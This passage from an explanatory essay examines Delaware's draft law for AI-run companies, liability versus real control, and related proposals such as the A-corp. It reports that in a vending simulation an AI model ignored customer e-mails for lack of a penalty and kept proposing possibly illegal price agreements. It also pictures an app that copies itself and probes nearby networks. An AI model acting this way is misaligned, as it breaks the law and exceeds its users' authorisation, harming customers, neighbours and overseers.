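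According to Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told a meeting that AI agents were already making transactions with no clear party accountable when things went wrong. *Moffatt* suggests that his claim is overstated when a known company uses the agent. The claim is more convincing when nobody can find the agent's owner, but an owner who hides today has little reason to apply for a supervised trial.

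The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, gave Spotlight Delaware a plainer reason for companies to apply: protection from liability. The state also has a motive, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new kind of company would be a huge benefit.

Some critics think the protection goes too far. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found it too generous and poorly justified. *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts it would work as intended. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

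Jenkins doesn't give Lipton's reasons, but the draft's wording offers one possible ground for doubt. Suppose an AIC has assets of $1 million, no debts and a required minimum of $250,000. Its agent then causes harm, and a court orders the company to pay $3 million. To meet the capital rules again, the company needs assets of more than $3.25 million, so the member has to add over $2.25 million, and a creditor can enforce that duty. But under another section, she isn't liable for the company's debts merely because she is the member. Judges would have to decide which rule takes priority. If the capital rule does, limited liability protects her from very little.

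On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement in the plan. The committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cited "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". TechSpot reports that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, and that the governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

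Transparency is a reasonable concern because the draft exempts from public disclosure the records that applicants and participants submit. The public would depend largely on the state's own reports to learn how the trial went. On 19 November, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state legislature. Spotlight Delaware expected a legislator to introduce it in 2027.

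### The A-corp and other proposals

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It starts from the problem of identifying which AI did something. In its opening example, set in 2030, an AI app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The app makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model, and sends cheaper agents to probe nearby networks. If one of them damages a neighbour's router, it is hard to say which AI was responsible, or even how many there were.

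An A-corp would give the neighbour one company to sue, much as an AIC would. The larger difference is that Delaware's draft relies on the member and state officials to discipline the agent, while *How to Count AIs* expects the AI-run entities themselves to respond rationally to liability.

There is a little evidence for this. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore customers' e-mails because it saw no clear penalty, so a penalty might have changed its decision. But the same model kept proposing price agreements after recognising that they could be illegal. Legal incentives would work on such an agent only if it expected to be caught. They would also make the owner's supervision less necessary, which may be good for the neighbour but doesn't give the owner more control.

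In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes rewarding the registration of AI agents with limited liability. Courts could still make owners pay if they abused that protection. Like the other two proposals, this would make it easier to find somebody responsible.

### Someone to answer, someone in control

A company, board, officer or member can be held legally responsible for a decision after the event, whether or not they could have prevented the harm. But naming a responsible person in a statute does not give that person the information, time, skill and working software needed to control the decision before harm occurs.

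Liability gives people a reason to acquire the means of control. A director who might have to pay for ignored alerts will want to see the alerts. The incentive works best when control is practical to obtain, and less well when the person can insure the risk or when taking the blame is less of a burden than doing the job. If a company offers a manager an extra $20,000 a year to be the named overseer of its agents, and she has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 million, her expected loss is $10,000. She might sensibly accept even if she can't stop the agents.

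The gap can be wide when an AIC loses its agent. Suppose an AIC had to make the appliance maker's 400 daily decisions. If its agent failed on a Monday, the member would immediately have a legal duty to run the business, which is work for 13 people. She would probably appoint another agent by Tuesday after very little testing, and doing so would fully comply with the law.

Legislators could close some of the gap by requiring people to demonstrate control, not just accept responsibility. Delaware's draft already lets the committee attach conditions when it admits an applicant. In addition to a sworn statement that the applicant can terminate its agent, the committee could ask to watch someone terminate the agent and then run the business without it for a day.
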